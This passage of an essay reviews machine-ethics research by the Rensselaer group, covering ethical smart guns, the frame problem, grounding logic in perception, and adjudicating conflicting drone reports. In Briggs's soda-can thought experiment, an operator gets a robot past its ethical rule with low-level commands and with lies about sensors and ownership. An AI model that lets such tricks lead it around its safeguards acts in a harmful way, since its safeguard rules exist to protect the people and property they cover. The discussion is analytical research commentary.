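Preventing people from achieving their goals in this way is forbidden unless the doctrine of double effect overrides the ban. The AI first proves that firing is forbidden, then looks for an override. If it can't prove one, it locks the gun.

The definition fits the case badly. A man who fires into a crowd of strangers may not know what any of them intends, so he may not count as preventing anything. But a chess player who sees what her opponent is planning and blocks it meets all four conditions. The override is also circular as described, because double effect permits an action only if it isn't forbidden, and whether this action is forbidden depends on double effect. The program must avoid this somehow, perhaps by checking only other prohibitions at that step.

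In the second simulation, double effect permits killing the gunman to save four officers. The group's 2017 procedure for identifying means would support this verdict, but for a strange reason. When the prover removes every formula that mentions the gunman, it also removes the danger he poses, so the officers still survive and his death doesn't count as a means of saving them. By the same reasoning, if an innocent patient were killed to stop his infection from killing four others, his death wouldn't count as a means either.

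The paper reports building only two simulations, both run on a laptop. The Next Web's *Researchers propose ‘ethically correct AI’ for smart guns* (2021) points out that the paper doesn't describe an actual smart gun, and that it takes "a leap of faith" to assume an AI could distinguish a home invasion from domestic violence. The paper requires that the AI be able to learn the intentions of any human it oversees, but a would-be killer has every reason to hide them.

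A mistake by such a gun also has different consequences from a mistake by a robot's substrate. If the substrate is too strict, the robot stops, but if the gun is too strict or its search takes too long, it locks in the hands of someone defending herself.

Bringsjord and his coauthors expect the objection that criminals will use guns without any AI. They reply that other machines could guard against this. In a city full of sensors, AIs could have noticed the men who attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris on their way there and obstructed them. This would mean watching everyone who travels through the city. The paper also wants AIs to be ethically correct where local laws diverge wildly from "standard Occidental ethical theories". In such places, the machines would overrule local law as well as individuals, on the authority of whoever chose their code.

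The paper's most practical suggestion is a car that shuts down when its driver is drunk. More than 10,000 people died in drunk-driving crashes in the United States in 2017. A breath sensor and a fixed limit are enough, so the car doesn't need to reason about anyone's goals or intentions.

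## Getting facts from the world into the logic

A breath sensor gives a car one number to compare with a fixed limit. Most of the codes that the Rensselaer group considered need richer premises, such as "this patient is in pain" or "the people in that building are civilians", and a theorem prover takes every premise as given. If one is false or missing, a valid proof can license a harmful act, as with the insulin in the painkiller vial. This grounding objection covers several failures, which need different remedies:

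- A symbol may pick out the wrong things. If a programmer ties Patient(x) to wearing a hospital wristband, a visitor who collapses in the corridor isn't a patient, and the robot owes her nothing.
- Perception may be inaccurate. The patient has a wristband, but her sleeve hides it from the camera.
- The robot may not know what its action will lead to. It moves a bed without inferring that this will pull out the patient's drip.
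- People may tell the robot something false, by mistake or on purpose.

*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) discusses the first time an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. Several grave design errors kept the car from recognizing the pedestrian and stopping in time. A prover with a rule against hitting pedestrians would not have helped, because it would have lacked the premise that a pedestrian was there.

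### One rule and a few soda cans

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs used a thought experiment to show that even a perfect ethical reasoner is open to this objection. He imagined a robot with only one rule, so that nobody could blame its ethics for what went wrong. The robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. It is in a room with several towers of different colors and knows who owns each one. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator wants it knocked down.

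When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then uses low-level commands to turn the robot toward the tower and tells it to go straight, and it crashes into the tower.

In DCEC, with m for the robot, the rule for the red tower might be

O(m, t, ¬owns(operator, red), ¬happens(action(m, knock(red)), t))

Going straight is a different type of action, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Somebody has to add what going straight does:

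∀x∀t (holds(ahead(x), t) → initiates(action(m, forward), toppled(x), t))

The rule also has to cover every action with that effect, whatever its name:

∀α∀t (initiates(action(m, α), toppled(red), t) → O(m, t, ¬owns(operator, red), ¬happens(action(m, α), t)))

With these two additions, the robot refuses to go straight when the red tower is directly ahead. But the red tower might be hidden behind a blue one, or the blue one might fall against it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the programmer needs axioms for each ability and for how the abilities combine. (After some repainting, color no longer shows who owns what.)

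The Rensselaer group's partners ran into the same difficulty with DIARC, the Tufts robot architecture. According to Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing*, their team first gave DIARC a list of forbidden actions, which the software only has to look up. They then let people list forbidden states, because it is often easier to name a bad state than every action that could produce it. With forbidden states, the software has to work out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one. If the planned state doesn't, the search may never end, and Scheutz and Malle did not know how best to limit it.

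### The frame problem

Briggs connects the soda cans to the frame problem. In its original form, described by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969, the problem was how a logic can represent what an action leaves unchanged without a separate axiom for each unaffected thing. In the event calculus, states persist until an event ends them, so nobody has to write an axiom saying that moving the blue tower leaves the red one standing.

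The philosopher Daniel Dennett later posed the wider problem of how a machine can find the consequences that matter among all those that don't. In his story, a robot pulls a wagon out of a room to rescue the spare battery on it. A bomb is on the same wagon, and the robot doesn't infer that the bomb will come out too. An improved model checks one implication after another, most of them irrelevant, until the bomb goes off. The next model also runs out of time, because it is listing the implications it has decided to ignore.

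The event calculus solves the original problem by assuming that the recorded events and effects are the only relevant ones, which can make the wider problem more dangerous. If nobody has written an axiom about going straight, the prover can conclude that the red tower will stay up. If the code also permits any movement that topples nobody else's tower, the robot then has a proof that going straight is permissible. The Rensselaer group's strict 2006 standard, which requires a proof of permission, fails here too, because the proof relies on the false premise that going straight leaves the tower standing.

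Adding more axioms leads to the same overload that Dennett's later robots had. Briggs imagines a robotic weapon that computes millions of ways its operators might be misusing it while an enemy attacks. Military buyers might therefore prefer to leave the ethical software out. Ronald Arkin had proposed letting an operator override the ethical check after entering credentials, so that the override could later be traced to that operator. Briggs points out that this would also avoid the overload, but in the soda-can case it would give the decision to the person the robot is supposed to resist.

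### Lying to the robot

Briggs next supposes that the programmers have fixed the problem with low-level commands, and that the robot believes whatever its operator tells it. The operator says the robot's sensor is malfunctioning and the tower in front of it is really green, so the robot knocks the tower down.

The next version can test its own sensors and trusts them over what people say. The operator now claims that the red tower's former owner gave it away just before the experiment, and the robot knocks the tower down again.

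The programmers then make the robot stop believing any operator who has ordered something forbidden. This stops the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to honest people. One user forgets which tower is whose, gives a forbidden order by mistake, and can't explain the mistake because the robot no longer believes them.

The lie about ownership seems the most serious of these for a hospital. A robot can check a color with a better camera, but it has to learn from people, or from records they keep, who owns a tower, whether a patient has consented to an operation, and whether the person giving orders is the patient's doctor.

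Briggs suggests that the robot should find out what the operator thinks. Three facts would identify an operator with bad intentions:

- The operator knows the rule.
- The operator knows that going straight will topple the red tower.
- The operator still wants the robot to go straight.

In Briggs's sample dialogue, the robot objects that it will hit the red tower if it goes straight, and the operator apologizes. A liar would have to answer differently, though Briggs admits that it is hard to judge honesty from what people say. He compares the problem to one a doctor faces when a patient who may be an addict asks for painkillers. The doctor has to consider several explanations of what the patient says and test them.

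DCEC can express all three facts with its operators for knowledge and desire, which is an advantage over a logic without them. Its rule for speech, R12, is less helpful. Under this rule, a hearer believes that speakers believe what they say. This alone gives the robot a belief about the operator's mind and none about the tower, so it does not make the robot as gullible as Briggs's. But to recognize the claim about the green tower as a lie, the robot has to believe that the operator does *not* believe it, while R12 makes the robot believe that the operator does. The robot's beliefs are then contradictory, and by the rule for belief (R_B) it believes everything, including the lie and that the red tower belongs to the operator.

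### "Solving all of AI"

In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argues more generally that ethical behavior is extremely hard to automate because it requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. Briggs's robot illustrates the first claim, since it needs vision, some physics, language and a way to judge whom to trust in order to follow one rule about soda cans.

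McDermott's second claim depends on a distinction between reasoning about ethics and making ethical decisions. He holds that an ethical decision-maker must know what it is like to face a conflict between its own interests and what ethics prescribes. A program that derives correct verdicts may never face such a conflict. The Rensselaer group can concede this with little harm to its project, because a hospital would accept a robot that never feels tempted.

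The first claim is the more serious objection, but how serious depends on where the robot works. In a pharmacy where every vial has a barcode and a machine moves the vials along fixed tracks, a robot can get most of its facts from a database. This requires far less from AI than a robot that walks around a ward and talks to people. The group advises against deploying robots where nobody can state the ethical code. The grounding objection is a reason to also restrict them to places where they can obtain the facts that the code mentions.

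Bello and Bringsjord themselves raised related doubts in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013). They asked machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with data on how people make moral judgments. They held out no hope for a machine that always does the right thing by some general ethic and also explains itself in terms a human partner would understand. Seven years earlier, they and Arkoudas had proposed something very close to that, a robot that has a proof for every action, which people can read in English.

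Their alternative was to model the everyday concepts behind moral intuitions. They took one case about the self and causal responsibility, and built on an earlier computational model of mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. They suggested that much of the variation in people's answers comes from how mindreading interacts with how the mind organizes concepts. This hypothesis is about human judgment and has initial results. It suggests that a robot without a model of other minds will often disagree with its overseers about who is responsible for what, but it doesn't establish that every moral machine needs mindreading. Briggs's operator gives a more practical reason for a robot to model other minds.

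A robot can also go wrong because its programmers described an action badly, even when its sensors work and everybody is honest. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu coauthored, Louise Dennis gives the example of a smart home that follows the principle of double effect. The household has to evacuate at night, so the home should turn on the lights, which consume electricity. If the programmers have listed consuming resources as a harm and as an intended effect of turning on the lights, the principle forbids turning them on, and the family has to find its way out in the dark. To prevent this, someone has to record either that the consumption is unintended or that it isn't harmful. Dennis recommends checking such descriptions as well as the reasoning, for example with a model checker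 that explores every path through a scenario.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are much more confident in their part of that paper. They describe a freight yard where a robot sees that a runaway train will destroy five robots unless it flips a switch, which will destroy one. Its percepts trigger the doctrine of double effect, and it flips the switch. The story leaves out the hard part, which is getting from camera images to the fact that five robots are on the track and will still be there when the train arrives. But all four authors agree that it is often hard to tell when an ethical principle applies to a concrete situation, and that testing, consulting stakeholders and monitoring robots after deployment are currently essential. This is a considerable concession from Bringsjord, who had warned in 2006 that relying on enumerative induction would get people killed.

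### Degrees of belief

The group's most direct reply is that DCEC distinguishes what is true from what an agent believes, so a misread label can be treated as the robot's belief rather than as a fact about the vial. This distinction helps when people later decide whether to blame the robot or its makers, but it doesn't stop the robot from giving the patient insulin by mistake.

Ordinary belief in DCEC is also all or nothing. In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) added degrees of belief, drawing on the epistemology of Roderick Chisholm, who devised the paradox about neglected duties. They wanted a system that could justify its uncertainty to the people who use it, and they demonstrated theirs with a proposed solution to the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that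 they all will.

The appendix to *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) presents a later version of the calculus, in which beliefs have a strength from −6 to 6. Perceiving something produces a belief of strength 4, whereas in plain DCEC it produces knowledge. An agent can draw conclusions only from premises that don't contradict one another, and a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise.

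These are good changes because a camera error no longer proves that the vial contains a painkiller, and the robot that catches a liar no longer has to believe everything. But the rule about the weakest premise overstates the strength of conclusions that depend on many uncertain premises. Suppose a proof needs twenty independent sensor readings, each with a 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is about 36 percent, yet the conclusion gets the same strength as a single reading. The rule for perception also doesn't distinguish between sensors, so a reading from a dirty camera in a smoky room gets the same strength as one from a clean camera in daylight.

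### Four reports about one building

The 2021 paper is mainly about what to do when reports conflict. In its example, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists in an old hospital are planning to attack civilians, and it wants to know whether it may destroy the building. An "adjudicator" program applies the doctrine of double effect. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the answer depends only on the clause that requires the good to sufficiently outweigh the harm. This clause is satisfied only if there are attackers inside and no civilians.

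The adjudicator uses four levels of belief for the claim that the clause about good and harm is *not* met. At level 1, it believes that at least one other agent believes the claim. At level 2, it also finds believing the claim more reasonable than withholding judgment, and at level 3, more reasonable than believing the opposite. Level 4 requires every agent to believe the claim.

| Time | New report | Is the clause met, according to the reporter? | Adjudicator's belief that it is not met |
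|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | High-altitude drone: nobody is inside. | no | level 3 |
| t₂ | Faulty low-altitude drone: someone is both inside and not inside. | no opinion | level 2 |
| t₃ | Radar: two people are assembling a weapon. | yes | level 1 |
| t₄ | Repaired low-altitude drone: they are civilians with a car engine. | no | level 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that destroying the building would violate the doctrine, so the two civilians survive. ShadowProver took about 13 seconds in total to reason about the four reports, although Bringsjord and colleagues had implemented only part of the system.

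The verdict is right, but it depends partly on a false report. The high-altitude drone reported that the building was empty, which counts against destroying it because an empty building contains no attackers. This makes the final tally two to one against destruction. Without that drone, the radar and the repaired drone would have been tied.

The result also depends on which claim the adjudicator tests by majority vote. If it tested the claim that the building is free of civilians, the reports from the high-altitude drone and the radar would both imply that it is, and the only accurate report would be outvoted two to one. Two of the three reports also imply that somebody is inside, and two imply that nobody inside is planning an attack. Combining these majority results would put people in the building who are neither civilians nor attackers, which none of the machines reported.

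Researchers who study judgment aggregation have proved impossibility theorems about problems of this kind. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their agents supply arguments as well as opinions, and that the adjudicator can prefer the stronger argument. This would be the right remedy, since looking through a window gives better evidence about a car engine than a radar image does. But the four levels, as defined, depend only on which agents believe what.

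The formula does not count agents properly. In the English version of the definition, a claim is more reasonable if more agents believe it. The formula requires only that for every agent with the rival opinion there is some agent with this one. The same agent can serve each time, so one drone can match a hundred that hold the rival opinion. The table mostly follows the English version, but at t₂ one machine believes the claim and one has no opinion, which is a tie and should give level 1.

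Adjudication is most useful for errors of perception, provided that several sensors observe the same thing and fail independently. Giancola and colleagues apply the idea to cars by weighing arguments from logic against arguments from neural networks. In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues extended their work on inductive logic to compromised perception. None of these methods helps a robot if its only camera is wrong or if its witnesses have all been told the same lie.

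Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge the objection about perception in the 2021 paper. Their reasoning starts only after something else has turned sense data into formulas, and they say they "took liberties" in assuming that the machines could see so well. They leave the problem of perception to specialists. The Nao and medical-kit demonstrations had similarly relied on people for most of the relevant facts.

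They also imagine a critic who complains that the robot's knowledge appears "as if by magic". They plan to connect their reasoners to existing knowledge databases and suggest that reasoning can produce new knowledge from what a robot perceives. The databases would help with general facts, such as which drugs slow breathing, but not with what is in a particular vial. New conclusions are only as good as the percepts and rules behind them, as in the case of the dinner guest Robert.

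### From English to formulas

People can also give a robot facts in English. The RAIR Lab built a parser that translates controlled English into DCEC* in real time. Controlled English has a limited grammar, which makes sentences easier for a program to interpret. It suits overseers who are writing an ethical code and have time to rephrase a sentence, but a wounded soldier will not stick to its grammar.

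The lab's own example shows how an ordinary sentence can mislead a parser. A commander tells a robot, "If you need the med kit, it will be at location bravo." A literal parser produces

need → at(kit, bravo)

The commander means that the kit is at bravo whether or not the robot needs it. With the literal formula, a robot that doesn't need the kit can't tell anyone else where it is. The result is worse if somebody has moved the kit. The robot can then prove ¬need from need → at(kit, bravo) and ¬at(kit, bravo), so it concludes that it doesn't need the kit even if a soldier is bleeding in front of it. The lab worked on methods for recognizing such sentences by checking whether the condition is relevant to the rest of the sentence.

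Large language models now make this kind of translation much easier. They can translate free English, including a sentence like the commander's, and models that accept images can describe a scene in words or formulas. They can also predict consequences that nobody wrote down, such as that a tower of cans will fall if a robot drives straight at it. This eases the frame problem in practice, because programmers no longer have to think of every axiom in advance.

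Translating sentences into formulas also introduces a risk of error. A prover can reject a formula with a missing bracket, but it will accept a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. The translation has to be very accurate because a proof may use many formulas. If a model translates 99 of every 100 sentences correctly and its errors are independent, a set of fifty premises has about a 61 percent chance of being entirely correct. At 95 percent accuracy, the chance is about 8 percent. Many of the errors will be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

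Joining learned components to logical ones also remains difficult. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) calls it an open challenge to build a unified architecture that combines sophisticated ethical theories with adaptive learning. Slowik's robot, which joins learned vision to a logical planner, could not handle a partly blocked view.

Overseers can catch some translation errors by having two models translate the same sentence and using a prover to check whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a person decides which is right. A program can also turn each formula back into English for the overseers to read, which fits the group's original demand for proofs in plain language. These checks would probably catch the mistake about the med kit, unless both models made it and the overseers missed it too.

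They would not catch the lie about the red tower, because "The former owner gave me the tower" is easy to translate and every model would produce much the same formula. To find out that the claim is false, the robot would have to ask the former owner or consult a record that the operator can't change.
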